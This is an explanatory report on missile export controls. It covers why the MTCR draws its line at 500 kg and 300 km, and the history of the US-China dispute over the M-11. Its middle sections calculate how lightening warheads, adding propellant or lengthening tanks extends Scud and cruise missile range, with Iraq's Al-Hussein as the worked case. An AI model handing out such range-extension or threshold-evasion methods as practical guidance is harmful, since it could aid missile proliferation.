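# The payload-range trade-off and capability-based definitions in missile export controls

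## Why does the missile control regime draw its line at 500 kilograms and 300 kilometres?

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is a voluntary arrangement among supplier states that agree to restrain their own exports of missiles and missile technology. Canada, France, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany announced it on 16 April 1987, and thirty-five states now take part. Under its central rule, members agree to refuse nearly all exports of complete rockets and unmanned aircraft able to carry a payload of at least 500 kilograms to a range of at least 300 kilometres. Payload is the mass a missile carries or delivers that does not serve to keep it flying, and range is the greatest distance it can travel, measured over the Earth's surface.

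A missile flies farther with a lighter payload, so a seller can truthfully describe the same missile in several ways, some above the threshold and some below it. Governments have argued for decades over which description should count. The answer depends partly on what the regime's founders intended the two numbers to achieve.

### From a directive to a regime

The spread of missiles has concerned the United States since at least the rocket race between Egypt and Israel in the early 1960s, but it became a significant issue in Washington only in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Bowen (1997), in *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation*, attributes this partly to Soviet sales of the Scud-B, a short-range ballistic missile, to Arab states. He gives more weight to Israel, Libya, South Korea, Taiwan and India, which were developing their own rockets alongside civilian and suspected military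 nuclear programmes. Ozga (1994), in *A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime*, lists the events that alarmed Washington. South Korea tested a ballistic missile in 1978, Iraq tried to buy retired rocket stages from Italy in 1979, India launched a space rocket in July 1980, and a West German firm tested a rocket in Libya in 1981.

All five programmes that Bowen names relied on components and know-how from a small group of mostly industrialised countries, and much of it also had civilian uses. This dependence made a policy aimed at suppliers look workable. President Reagan adopted one on 30 November 1982 in National Security Decision Directive 70, the White House's *Nuclear Capable Missile Technology Transfer Policy* (1982). He defined a nuclear-capable missile as an unmanned vehicle that already had the equipment to deliver a nuclear warhead, or one that "could reasonably be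 modified" to carry one beyond the immediate battlefield. The directive contains no figure for weight or distance. Reagan excluded most short-range conventional weapons, allowed exemptions for certain allies, and told his officials to seek other supplier nations' cooperation.

The United States first raised the matter with Britain in late 1982 or early 1983, and the other five governments joined soon afterwards. According to Ozga, all seven first met in June 1983 and reached a consensus in March 1985. They agreed to apply the restrictions before these officially took effect, but delayed the public announcement because France was demanding American concessions over the Treaty of Rarotonga, which created a nuclear-free zone in the South Pacific. The negotiators were concerned with trade as well as security, and Bowen writes that they hoped common rules would stop any of the seven from gaining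 a commercial advantage over the rest.

The regime leaves out manned aircraft, although a bomber can also deliver a nuclear weapon. Bowen reports that at the Washington press conference in 1987, an administration official argued that missiles offered far greater speed and surprise, and that governments had no feasible way to impose comparable controls on an aircraft market worth tens of billions of dollars a year.

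### What the members promise

The MTCR describes itself as an informal political understanding that places no legally binding obligation on its members. They share a set of guidelines and a list of controlled items, the annex, and each government applies both through its own law. The U.S. Government's *Missile Technology Control Regime* (1987), the fact sheet that carried the original guidelines, reserved every transfer decision to Washington's "sole and sovereign judgment". The British minister William Waldegrave likewise told Parliament in January 1990 that controls "remain the national responsibility of each participating country", according to Hansard (1990), the official record of debates.

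The regime has no inspectorate or formal secretariat, and no member can veto another's sale. France circulates the documents and hosts the meetings held between annual plenaries. If one member has refused an export and notified the others, they commit to consulting it before considering a sale of the same item. The governments concerned discuss questions of compliance directly with each other.

An early case showed how much this left to bilateral pressure. In the winter of 1987–88 it emerged that many West European firms, some from member states, were supplying Argentina's Condor II, a rocket with a projected range of 800 to 1,000 kilometres. One was the Italian company SNIA-BPD. As Ozga recounts, the United States enforced the regime's common standard itself, blocking exports of American technology to the company to press Italy to stop the sales. It resumed those exports in April 1988 after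 Italy had addressed its concerns.

Category I of the two-part annex covers the most sensitive items. These are complete systems that meet the 500-kilogram and 300-kilometre threshold, factories specially designed to make them, and major subsystems such as rocket stages, engines, guidance sets and re-entry vehicles. The 1987 guidelines set "a strong presumption to deny" transfers of these items. A government may approve a transfer only on rare occasions, after it has obtained binding undertakings from the recipient government and has itself taken responsibility for ensuring that the item is used only for its stated purpose. This exception does not apply to production facilities for Category I items.

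Category II holds the remaining items, which in 1987 meant propellants, structural materials, navigation instruments, test equipment and similar goods, many with civilian uses. Governments judge these exports case by case, weighing the risk of nuclear proliferation, the recipient's missile and space programmes, the likely end use and any relevant treaties. At first, governments refused few exports across the two categories. Ozga counts 29 licences denied by the United States in the regime's first 29 months, and 13 denials reported by other members.

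The exact position of the threshold mattered a great deal under the original list because, according to the American summary of the 1987 annex, Category II included no complete missiles. A missile that fell short of the threshold was therefore not controlled as a complete system, unless it contained a removable Category I subsystem, which could place it in Category I. Its components might also still be listed. Apart from these exceptions, a few kilometres or kilograms could separate a sale that members had promised almost never to make from one that the list did not restrict. The members later added a Category II entry for other complete systems that can reach 300 kilometres.

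### Where the two numbers came from

The members keep their negotiating records confidential, partly because they share intelligence. The public reasons for the numbers come from government releases and from specialists who wrote about the regime afterwards, although one participant, the Pentagon official Richard Speier, did publish a first-hand history of the talks. In its foreword, Vann Van Diepen, who led the American government's interagency work on the regime from 1991 to 2006, writes that some of the negotiated texts "remain routinely misunderstood to this day" (Speier 1995, *The Missile Technology Control Regime*).

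Published accounts broadly agree that the 500-kilogram payload figure represents the weight of a first-generation nuclear warhead. Wolfsthal (1994), in *U.S. and Chinese Views on Proliferation*, attributes the number to intelligence analysts' consensus estimate that such a weapon would weigh at least that much. Bowen likewise describes it as the perceived minimum for an unsophisticated warhead. A Canadian government background paper, which Ozga cites, makes the looser claim that new nuclear states would probably begin with relatively heavy and rather crude weapons.

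The Canadian reasoning suggests only that a new nuclear state's first bombs would probably weigh at least 500 kilograms. A missile that cannot carry that much over a useful distance is therefore unlikely to deliver one, but governments cannot rule it out when they decide whether to allow its export. A state that later learns to build lighter warheads can put them on smaller missiles. The estimate also does not apply to chemical or biological warheads, which can fit on much smaller rockets and which the members added to the regime's purpose some years later.

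The accounts differ more on the range figure. Bowen ties it to "strategic distances in the most compact theaters where nuclear-armed missiles might be used", by which the founders mainly meant the Middle East. In Ozga's summary of the Canadian paper, 300 kilometres matches the distances in most theatres where a state might consider using nuclear missiles. On Bowen's account, a missile with a shorter range would have little strategic value anywhere. The Canadian account implies that some theatres are smaller, and that a missile with a range of 250 kilometres could be a strategic weapon there.

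According to the Canadian paper, officials also had an administrative reason for choosing 300 kilometres, which they considered a convenient and achievable figure around which to build export controls. Seven governments with different industries and customers had to accept the same limit, so a figure they could all administer was useful regardless of the geography of the Middle East.

Wolfsthal gives a different origin for the range figure. He writes that the negotiators modelled the parameters on the Scud-B, the most widely exported ballistic missile in history, and he puts its range at 300 kilometres. Bowen gives 280 kilometres, which would put the supposed model just below the range threshold. Wolfsthal cites no document for the connection and mentions it only in passing, while rebutting another author's argument about China. The Canadian paper is better evidence of what the founders said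 they were doing, since one of them issued it on the day of the announcement. The two explanations are compatible, though, because the Scud-B would have been the obvious example for officials looking for a round number that described a crude nuclear missile in a small theatre.

If the Scud-B was the model, the seven governments based their limits on a missile that none of them sold. The Soviet Union dominated the trade in complete missiles during the 1970s and 1980s but did not take part in the talks. Washington officially said it wanted to settle the rules with close allies first and invite others later. Bowen thinks it more likely that American officials expected Moscow to be uninterested or hostile, given the money and influence it earned from missile exports.

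### The Soviet suggestion of 1989

In May 1989 the Soviet press agency Novosti quoted Victor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, as favouring stricter limits of 200 kilograms and 150 kilometres, down from 500 kilograms and 300 kilometres. The change would have placed the Soviet Union's own Scud-B well inside the controls. Ozga reports that Soviet officials called the existing restrictions "inadequate and imperfect" and complained that the members did not restrict technology transfers among themselves.

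It is hard to judge how seriously Moscow meant Karpov's figures, which reached the West as a remark in the press. The Soviet Union was outside the regime and could not formally propose them. That month the American secretary of state, James Baker, was in Moscow trying to persuade his Soviet counterpart to join. The demand for tighter limits may have been a sincere position, a bargaining move, or a way to point out that the existing line suited the states that had drawn it.

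The members did not take up the idea. In June 1990 Waldegrave told Parliament that there were "no plans to lower the MTCR range and warhead parameters" (Hansard, 1990). A year later another minister, Douglas Hogg, was a little more open, saying that the government would need to look carefully at any proposal for change. He also recalled that the founders had set the parameters to combat the spread of delivery systems for nuclear weapons (Hansard, 1991). On that reasoning, a limit of 200 kilograms made little sense, since nobody expected a first bomb to be so light.

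Commercial interests and the regime's procedures also favoured keeping the Category I threshold at 500 kilograms and 300 kilometres, where it remains. Ozga observes that members regularly exported smaller missile systems to non-members, so a lower threshold would have cut into their sales. Changes to the annex require consensus, so any member can block them.

### A test of ability

The wording around the two numbers has mattered as much as the numbers. In the 1987 summary of the annex, Category I covers complete systems "capable of delivering at least a 500 kg payload" to at least 300 kilometres. A missile is therefore classified by what it can do, regardless of what the buyer intends, what the seller advertises, or which warhead it carries when it leaves the factory.

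Alongside ballistic and cruise missiles, the founders listed space launch vehicles, sounding rockets (which carry scientific instruments into the upper atmosphere), target drones and reconnaissance drones. These other systems are not ordinarily used as weapons, but each belongs in Category I if it can meet both figures. Governments consider intended use later, when they decide on a particular licence. A credible promise of peaceful use may help a buyer obtain one of the rare exceptions, but the system remains in Category I.

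Some of this thinking goes back to Reagan's directive, which addressed missiles that a buyer could reasonably modify. In 1987 the negotiators replaced that open judgement with figures that officials in seven capitals could apply. This gave them a common standard, but the summary of Category I omitted the phrase about modification, so the word "capable" had to cover it. According to the Arms Control Association's *MTCR Closes Some Loopholes*, the members did not define "range" or "payload" until a later plenary meeting in Warsaw. Until then, each government had to decide for itself what to weigh and which flight to measure when judging whether a missile could deliver 500 kilograms to 300 kilometres.

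## How can one missile fall on both sides of the line?

A ballistic missile's engine burns for only a minute or so. The missile then coasts like a thrown stone, and the distance it covers depends almost entirely on its speed, height and direction when the engine stops. With a lighter warhead, the same engine and propellant bring it to a higher speed, so it flies farther. A brochure that gives only the missile's range with a one-tonne warhead therefore doesn't directly show an official whether it can carry 500 kilograms to 300 kilometres.

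### From propellant to distance

A rocket moves forward by throwing mass backwards. As Garwin (1998), in *Range vs. difficulty for ballistic missile development*, explains, the momentum that the exhaust carries away at each instant equals the momentum that the rocket and its remaining propellant gain. The rocket grows lighter as its tanks empty, so each kilogram of exhaust adds more speed than the one before. Adding up these gains from ignition to burnout, when the engine stops, gives the rocket equation:

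speed gained = exhaust speed × ln (launch mass ÷ burnout mass)

The symbol "ln" stands for the natural logarithm. Both masses include the payload, but it makes up a much larger share of the burnout mass, so removing some of it raises the ratio. Suppose a missile weighs 6 tonnes at launch and 2 tonnes at burnout, a ratio of 3. Making the warhead half a tonne lighter reduces the masses to 5.5 and 1.5 tonnes and raises the ratio to almost 3.7. The exhaust speed stays the same because it depends on the propellant and the engine.

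The equation leaves out gravity and air resistance, which both reduce the speed a real missile reaches. Garwin estimates that gravity reduces the Scud-B's upward speed by about 0.69 kilometres per second during a 70-second burn (70 seconds multiplied by the acceleration of gravity). Fetter (1990), in *A Ballistic Missile Primer*, subtracts a single figure for both losses and treats it as nearly independent of payload.

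The last step turns speed into distance. A missile that leaves twice as fast stays up twice as long and covers twice as much ground in each second, so it flies four times as far. At the best launch angle, about 45 degrees, the distance equals the square of the speed divided by *g*, the acceleration of gravity. Fetter's version also allows for the height at which the engine stops:

range ≈ (burnout speed)² ÷ *g* + 2 × burnout altitude

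The missile covers half of the added distance while its engine is still running. It gains the other half because it starts coasting high above the ground and has farther to fall. Fetter uses this approximation for ranges below about 500 kilometres. Over longer distances, the Earth's surface curves away beneath the missile, so it flies somewhat farther than the formula predicts.

### The Scud-B with two warheads

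The Scud-B is a convenient example because it has a single stage and many countries have copied it. For Iran's nearly identical version, *Shahab-1 (Scud B-Variant)*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives a launch mass of 5,860 kilograms, including a 985-kilogram warhead. For North Korea's copy, the Federation of American Scientists' *Hwasong 5* gives up to 3,771 kilograms of propellant and a specific impulse, a measure of engine efficiency, of 230 seconds. Multiplying the specific impulse by *g* gives an exhaust speed of 2.256 kilometres per second. Subtracting the propellant from the launch mass leaves 2,089 kilograms at burnout, of which 1,104 kilograms is the empty missile.

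The calculation also assumes that the missile burns all its propellant and that its engine stops at an altitude of 30 kilometres, the figure Fetter lists, while the missile is climbing at 45 degrees. It also assumes that the range with the standard warhead is exactly 300 kilometres, that the losses to gravity and air resistance are the same for every payload, and that nothing about the missile changes except the weight of the warhead.

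With the standard warhead, the missile's speed gain before losses is 2.256 × ln (5,860 ÷ 2,089), or 2.33 kilometres per second. A range of 300 kilometres requires a burnout speed of 1.53 kilometres per second. The other 0.79 kilometres per second is lost to gravity and air resistance. Fetter assumes a loss of about 0.7 for this missile. Ahn and Kwon (2013), in *Analysis of the Flight Trajectory Characteristics of Ballistic Missiles*, simulated a Scud-B's flight in more detail and found a burnout speed of 1.56 kilometres per second, so the calibration looks reasonable.

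Replacing the standard warhead with one of 500 kilograms takes 485 kilograms off both masses. The speed gained becomes 2.256 × ln (5,375 ÷ 1,604), or 2.73 kilometres per second. Subtracting the same 0.79 leaves 1.94, and the range comes to about 440 kilometres. The same steps give the ranges for other payloads:

| Payload (kg) | Burnout speed (km/s) | Calculated range (km) | Fetter's estimate (km) | Does this description meet both MTCR figures? |
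|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 1.39 | 260 | – | No, the range is too short |
| 985 | 1.53 | 300 (assumed) | 300 (for 1,000 kg) | Yes |
| 750 | 1.71 | 360 | – | Yes |
| 500 | 1.94 | 440 | 450 | Yes |
| 450 | 1.99 | 460 | – | No, the payload is too small |
| 250 | 2.21 | 560 | 560 | No, the payload is too small |

A seller could truthfully describe this missile as carrying 1,200 kilograms to 260 kilometres, or 450 kilograms to 460 kilometres. The first description falls short of the regime's 300-kilometre range figure and the second falls short of its 500-kilogram payload figure, although the missile can carry 500 kilograms well past 300 kilometres. China could likewise place its M-11 below the threshold by stating a short range with a heavy payload.

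The Scud-B's published figures are enough to put it on both sides of the line. If it can carry 985 kilograms only 280 kilometres, Bowen's figure, then by the same method removing about 90 kilograms would extend its range to 300 kilometres, and reducing the payload to 500 kilograms would extend it to about 415.

These results are approximate, but other estimates agree fairly well. In Ahn and Kwon's simulation, the Scud-B gains 31 kilometres for every 100 kilograms removed, which implies a range of about 455 kilometres with a 500-kilogram payload. *An Analysis of the North Korean Nodong Missile* (Wright and Kadyshev, 1994) models a heavier Scud-B, with 4,000 kilograms of propellant and an empty mass of 1,385 kilograms. Applying the steps above to those masses gives about 415 kilometres. The estimates differ by a few tens of kilometres, but all are well above 300 kilometres.

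Halving the Scud-B's payload increases its range by a little under half, because the engine still has to accelerate the tanks, the structure and itself. Even with no payload, the missile would fly only about 730 kilometres. The gain is smaller for China's much larger DF-3, because its payload makes up a smaller share of its burnout mass. Fetter estimates that the DF-3 flies 2,800 kilometres with two tonnes and 3,400 with one, an increase of about a fifth.

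This assumes that the amount of propellant stays the same. Fetter calculates that if engineers could replace the missing warhead weight with propellant, the Scud-B would carry 500 kilograms to 530 kilometres, 80 kilometres farther than by lightening the warhead alone. The extra propellant needs space, but a smaller warhead may free some of it. Wright, in *An Analysis of the North Korean Missile Program*, calculates that a slightly more efficient Scud could carry 700 kilograms to 500 kilometres in this way, with a body hardly any longer. It is debatable whether a missile altered so slightly is still the one the exporter sold.

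An operator can also fly a missile short of its maximum range. Ahn and Kwon find that launching a 1,000-kilometre missile at a steep 71 degrees halves its range, and stopping the engine early has a similar effect. A short test flight is therefore weak evidence that a missile has a short range. When North Korea tested its Nodong in May 1993, the missile flew no more than 500 kilometres, about half its estimated range. Wright and Kadyshev think this was deliberate, because the Sea of Japan is only 750 kilometres wide along the line of flight and two North Korean ships had been waiting near the impact area.

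### Iraq's Al-Hussein

Iraq traded payload for range during its war with Iran in the 1980s. Iran could hit Baghdad with ordinary Scud-Bs, but Tehran was more than 500 kilometres from the nearest Iraqi launch sites. Iraq therefore modified the Scud-B to make the Al-Hussein, which had a range of 600 to 650 kilometres. Iraq fired 189 of them at Iran between 29 February and 20 April 1988, according to the Washington Institute's *Assessing Iraq's Al-Husayn Missiles* (1991).

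A lighter warhead accounts for only part of the extra range. Iranian specialists who examined recovered missiles found that Iraqi engineers had cut the tanks in half and inserted extra sections, 85 centimetres long in the oxidiser tank and 45 in the fuel tank. The Wisconsin Project, a research group that tracks the spread of weapons technology, reports that this made room for another 1,040 kilograms of propellant. Iraq took the sections from other Scuds, so it used three Scuds for every two Al-Husseins.

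In 1990, Fetter doubted that Iraq had added any propellant. He thought a lighter warhead alone could explain the range, but the missile would then have carried only about an eighth of its normal payload at 650 kilometres. The US Department of Defense later confirmed that Iraq had lengthened the tanks, which held about 5,000 kilograms of propellant instead of just under 4,000.

The weight of the warhead is still uncertain. The Washington Institute puts the payload at no more than about 190 kilograms. Garwin uses 300, taken from a group at MIT, and FAS's *Al Hussein / al-Husayn* gives 300 to 350. The Department of Defense says less than 500, and the Wisconsin Project about 500. The estimates probably differ partly because the sources count different things. The Wisconsin Project gives 190 kilograms as the weight of the explosive alone, down from 800 in the Scud-B, and attributes this to W.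 Seth Carus, who also wrote the Washington Institute's paper. The Washington Institute's figure may therefore leave out the casing.

The Scud-B calculation can also roughly separate the effects of the longer tanks and the lighter warhead. The tanks add 1,040 kilograms of propellant and about 80 kilograms of structure, based on the difference between Garwin's figures for the two empty missiles. With the longer tanks alone, the missile would carry the full 985-kilogram payload about 410 kilometres. An otherwise unmodified Scud-B with a 300-kilogram warhead would reach about 530 kilometres. Both changes together give about 680 kilometres, slightly more than the reported range, partly because the calculation ignores the additional loss to gravity during a longer burn. With the longer tanks, a 500-kilogram payload gives about 580 kilometres and a 190-kilogram payload gives about 750, so the true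 payload was probably between 300 and 500 kilograms.

An exporter could have described such a missile as carrying 300 kilograms, well below the MTCR's payload figure, even though it could have carried three times that weight more than 300 kilometres. The uncertainty has lasted even though Iranian specialists recovered fairly intact missile bodies and UN inspectors later examined Iraq's programme. A government judging a foreign missile before its sale would usually have less evidence.

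### What a lighter warhead costs

Fetter cautions that changing the payload substantially "is not a simple matter". The warhead sits in the nose, where its weight helps keep the missile pointing forwards. A lighter warhead moves the centre of gravity back and makes the missile less stable. The structure also has to withstand more force, because the same thrust accelerates a lighter missile more. Based on FAS's thrust figure of about 13,300 kilograms-force, the thrust on a Scud-B just before burnout is 6.4 times the missile's weight with the standard warhead and 8.3 times with a 500-kilogram one.

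Flying farther also makes the return through the atmosphere harsher than the Scud was designed for. Wright gives the heating rate as proportional to air density multiplied by the cube of the speed. To fly 600 kilometres instead of 300, a Scud needs about one and a half times the burnout speed, so the heating rate at a given altitude more than triples. *The Proliferation of Delivery Systems* (US Office of Technology Assessment, 1993) states that missiles with ranges under 300 kilometres never leave the atmosphere and so avoid an abrupt re-entry.

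The Al-Hussein had all these problems. Its warhead stayed attached to the empty body, as on the original Scud, so the whole missile re-entered the atmosphere. The Department of Defense attributes its instability to the altered balance combined with greater speed and heating, and says the missiles often broke up before impact. Iranian observers had reported such breakups in 1988, and Israeli and coalition forces saw them again when Iraq fired Al-Husseins during the 1991 Gulf War.

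Break-up made an already inaccurate missile less accurate. The usual measure of accuracy is the distance from the target within which half the missiles land. The Department of Defense puts this at about one kilometre for the Scud-B and 1.6 to 3.2 kilometres for the Al-Hussein. For a similar North Korean missile with a range of 500 kilometres, Wright and Kadyshev estimated about one kilometre if it stayed intact, 1.3 to 2.6 kilometres if the body separated from the warhead, and considerably more if the warhead then tumbled.

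These penalties matter less to a state that wants to hit a city. The Department of Defense reports that Iraq's missiles killed about 2,000 Iranians and that more than a quarter of Tehran's ten million people fled. The Houthi movement in Yemen has more recently accepted similar penalties. Savelsberg, in *Houthis have previously used modified Scud missiles to strike Israel*, simulated one of its Scud variants, which can fly 1,400 kilometres with an estimated 250 kilograms in its nose section. Cutting that weight to 100 kilograms, with no other change, raised the range to 1,656 kilometres. Central Israel is about 2,000 kilometres away, so he concludes that the Houthis probably lengthened the tanks as well. The resulting missiles are likely to be flimsy, which may explain why some failed in flight.

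A warhead also has to fit the missile. In May 1988 Iraq's nuclear scientists told its missile engineers that their planned bomb would weigh more than two tonnes, measure 1.25 metres across and need to travel 650 kilometres. The Scud is only 0.88 metres wide, and no Iraqi missile could meet those requirements. According to the UN inspection commission UNMOVIC, Iraq then pursued three options: building a wider missile, developing a version of the Al-Hussein that could carry one tonne 650 kilometres, or using an almost unmodified Scud-B and accepting a range of 300 kilometres. All three required the scientists to make the bomb smaller and lighter.

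### Why cruise missiles are different

A cruise missile is in effect a small pilotless aircraft with wings. Its engine runs for the whole flight and uses most of its fuel to overcome air resistance, whereas a ballistic missile uses its propellant to reach a high speed once. Most cruise missiles have jet engines, which take oxygen from the air. The Scud has to carry its own oxidiser, which makes up much of its launch weight.

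In level flight the wings hold up the missile's weight, and the engine's thrust matches the drag. The better the wings, the less drag they produce for a given amount of lift. As the missile burns fuel it becomes lighter and needs less thrust, so each remaining kilogram of fuel takes it a little farther. Adding up these distances gives the Breguet range equation, named after the French aircraft builder Louis Breguet:

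range = (speed × lift-to-drag ratio ÷ specific fuel consumption) × ln (launch weight ÷ weight when the fuel runs out)

Specific fuel consumption is the weight of fuel the engine burns per hour for each unit of thrust. The logarithm is the same as in the rocket equation, but here the range is proportional to the logarithm itself. A ballistic missile's range depends on the square of its speed, so it is more sensitive to the weight ratio.

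Suppose a cruise missile weighs 1,500 kilograms at launch, including a 500-kilogram warhead and 400 kilograms of fuel, and flies 1,000 kilometres. Halving the warhead and changing nothing else raises the range to about 1,240 kilometres, a gain of 24 per cent, compared with 47 per cent for the Scud-B after a similar cut. If engineers replace the lost 250 kilograms of warhead with fuel, the range rises to about 1,830 kilometres. Most of the benefit of a lighter warhead on a cruise missile therefore comes from the extra fuel the missile can carry.

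The amount of fuel that can replace the explosive depends on the space available. Explosive is roughly twice as dense as jet fuel, so the space left by 250 kilograms of it would hold only about 120 kilograms of fuel. This would give the made-up missile a range of about 1,530 kilometres. The engineers would also need to turn part of the warhead compartment into a tank, connect it to the engine and keep the missile balanced as the tank empties. This work may be fairly easy on some designs but may amount to building a new missile on others. Two cruise missiles with the same advertised payload and range can therefore differ a good deal in how much range a buyer could add.

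The same missile can have different ranges at different altitudes. Fetter's table of the atmosphere shows that air at 10 kilometres is about a third as dense as at sea level. A missile flying at that height meets much less resistance at the same speed, although generating enough lift in the thinner air adds back some drag. Small jet engines also tend to burn less fuel for the same thrust in colder air. The gain in range depends on the design, and some missiles have engines or controls that do not work well at that height.

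Armed forces often prefer to fly cruise missiles low, even though this reduces their range. The Office of Technology Assessment notes that cruise missiles get past defences by approaching at low altitude along winding routes. Winding routes also reduce how far away a target can be, because they are longer than the straight line to it. A manufacturer can truthfully advertise the range of a missile flown this way, but a buyer less concerned about radar can fly the same missile higher and straighter to a target well beyond that range. A range limit for cruise missiles therefore means little until governments agree on which flight path to use when measuring range.

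## Why did the United States and China disagree about the M-11?

The M-11 is a short-range ballistic missile that China developed in the 1980s, mainly for export. Wolfsthal gives its reported range as 280 kilometres with an 800-kilogram payload. Chinese officials argued that the MTCR did not cover the missile because this range was below the 300-kilometre threshold. American officials replied that it would fly more than 300 kilometres with a 500-kilogram warhead, which put it in Category I. The two governments argued for more than three years, while Chinese companies were supplying Pakistan.

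### What the brochure showed

According to Ozga, the China Precision Machinery Import-Export Corporation, which marketed the M-11, described it in a sales brochure as carrying an 800-kilogram warhead 180 miles, or about 290 kilometres. The brochure supported the Chinese claim about range, but it also showed that the missile could carry 300 kilograms more than the 500-kilogram threshold of the Missile Technology Control Regime.

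The M-11 would reach the 300-kilometre threshold if cutting its payload by 300 kilograms, to 500, added only 10 to 20 kilometres of range. At the rate Ahn and Kwon found for the Scud-B, the lighter payload would extend the M-11's range to about 370 kilometres, and a quarter of that rate would have been enough. The comparison is rough because the M-11 is a different missile, but the seller's own figures strongly support the American conclusion.

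Chen (1994), in *The Need for a Greater Chinese Role in Missile Nonproliferation Issues*, cites a much lower figure from the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, which put the M-11's range at only 120 to 150 kilometres. If that were right, China would have been right even on American terms, since a lighter warhead could hardly have doubled the range. But Chen took the figure from a Japanese news agency's report, and the brochure contradicts it. Sellers do exaggerate, but advertising twice the true range would have been very unusual.

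China's designers may have chosen the M-11's 280-kilometre range with the 300-kilometre limit in mind. A more ordinary explanation is that they wanted to match the Scud-B, the obvious competitor for a missile built for export, which Bowen lists with the same range.

### Sanctions and pledges, 1991 to 1993

American officials had worried about Chinese missile sales since March 1988, when China's sale of its much larger DF-3 to Saudi Arabia became known. In November 1990 Congress passed a law requiring the president to sanction foreign companies that traded in items on the MTCR annex if the items contributed to a Category I missile in a country outside the regime. The president could waive the sanctions. The M-11's classification therefore mattered even for sales of parts, which would not have triggered these sanctions if Washington had accepted that the M-11 was simply a 280-kilometre missile.

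In March 1991 an American assistant secretary of state, Richard Solomon, went to Beijing to protest about missile sales to Pakistan. He said afterwards that the Chinese had indicated they would honour the regime's parameters. About two weeks later the Chinese foreign minister, Qian Qichen, said that countries which had not attended the members' meeting "should not be called upon to assume corresponding obligations". Qian repeated the point in May.

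President George H. W. Bush announced sanctions on 27 May 1991 against two Chinese companies for selling M-11 parts and technology to Pakistan. The companies were the firm that had issued the brochure and the China Great Wall Industry Corporation, which launched satellites for foreign customers. *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (Kan, 2015), a report for the US Congress, dates the sanctions from 25 June. The sanctions halted cooperation on space launches and blocked the sale of 20 high-speed computers worth $30 million.

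The secretary of state, James Baker, obtained a verbal promise in Beijing that November. He told reporters that China was willing to accept the regime's guidelines and parameters, and that, according to Chinese officials, this "would cover what we refer to as the M-9, M-11 missiles". The M-9 is a Chinese missile with a range of 600 kilometres. China's official news agency reported only that China "may consider observing" the guidelines. On 1 February 1992 Qian confirmed in writing that China would follow them if the United States lifted its sanctions. The United States lifted them on 23 March. In April the American ambassador, Stapleton Roy, warned Beijing that the promise contained "no grandfather clause", meaning that China could not keep shipping M-11s to Pakistan under older contracts.

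Wolfsthal holds China to these promises because it made them knowing that the United States counted the M-11 as a controlled missile. This is a fair criticism of China's candour, but China could know how the United States read the promises without accepting that reading. The Bush administration lifted the sanctions without getting the M-11 named in the public wording, so each government could describe the promises to its own audience as it preferred.

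In September 1992 Bush approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan, and China threatened to withdraw its pledge. By December the State Department was investigating reports that China had delivered 24 M-11s to Pakistan. When Secretary of State Warren Christopher raised the M-11 with Qian in July 1993, Qian called the charges "simply fabricated".

On 24 August 1993, the Clinton administration imposed new sanctions on China's Ministry of Aerospace Industry, several bodies under it, and Pakistan's defence ministry. For two years, these organisations could not receive new American licences for items on the annex or American government contracts involving such items. The official finding again concerned Category II items related to the M-11, not complete missiles. Chen puts the value of the affected high-technology exports at $1 billion and names two American satellite makers, Hughes and Martin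 Marietta, among the losers. In January 1994, the administration allowed companies to export some communications satellites to China. Wolfsthal saw no change in Chinese behaviour as a result.

### The joint statement of October 1994

Serious negotiations began only in September 1994. On 4 October Christopher and Qian signed a joint statement in Washington. Under it, the United States would lift the 1993 sanctions, and China would then stop exporting ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable of reaching a range of at least 300 km" while carrying 500 kilograms or more.

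The State Department's *Joint US-PRC Statement on Missile Proliferation* (1994), a fact sheet issued the same day, gives the American explanation of "inherently capable". A missile fell under the ban if it could generate enough energy to deliver 500 kilograms to 300 kilometres, "regardless of its demonstrated or advertized combination of range and payload". Under this definition, neither a brochure's figures nor a deliberately short test flight could exempt a missile.

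The concession settled the principle, so China could no longer answer a question about a missile's capability by quoting its range with a heavy warhead. China's promise on complete missiles was stricter than the regime's rule because it allowed no exceptions. However, it covered only ground-to-ground missiles.

On the day of the signing, American officials described the new test in two ways. The State Department's version depends on how much energy a missile can generate. Scherr (1994) reports in *US, China Sign Agreement on Missile Exports*, a US government news service account, that Christopher said the regime also covered any missile that could be adapted to meet the threshold "through modification". Such a modification might be lengthening the tanks, as Iraq did. On the brochure's figures, the M-11 meets either test. A missile that could carry 500 kilograms only 250 kilometres would fail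 the State Department's test but might meet Christopher's.

Christopher called the Chinese commitment "not ambiguous". Wolfsthal, writing soon afterwards, noted that neither Qian nor his aides had mentioned the M-11 in their public statements. Chinese officials never conceded that the missile's inherent capability brought it under the guidelines, and some American officials worried privately about the omission. China had accepted inherent capability as the test without agreeing that the M-11 met it. It could still maintain that the missile lacked the necessary energy, though the brochure would have made that claim awkward.

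It was also unclear whether the ban covered parts. The United States had imposed both rounds of sanctions over sales of components and technology, but the specific promise in the joint statement concerned complete missiles. Christopher described the ban as also covering components, but the State Department listed a Chinese commitment to control missile-related exports under the current guidelines as a goal for later talks. Christopher also called the ban "verifiable", but the fact sheet doesn't describe how to verify it.

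The United States gave up little in return. It waived the sanctions on China on 1 November 1994, less than ten months before they would have expired, and kept those on Pakistan in place.

### What had already reached Pakistan

The missiles were probably already in Pakistan when Qian signed the joint statement in 1994. Kan writes that China delivered 34 M-11s in November 1992, nine months after Qian's written pledge. The promise in the statement applied only to future exports, so it did not cover those already delivered.

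The American government did not formally determine until 2000 that Chinese organisations had transferred complete missiles, and before then agreement on how to classify a missile was of limited use. In early 1994, Ozga listed a delay in M-9 and M-11 sales to Pakistan among the successes credited to the regime. In September 1996, the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* reported that the executive branch had still made no such determination about any Chinese sale since the one to Saudi Arabia.

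Bowen reports that in August 1996 it emerged that China was also supplying blueprints, technology and equipment for a factory in Pakistan to build M-11s. This help fell outside the clearest part of China's 1994 promise, which covered exports of finished missiles. It was arguably worse for the regime's purpose than exporting finished missiles, because the guidelines rule out all transfers of Category I factories.

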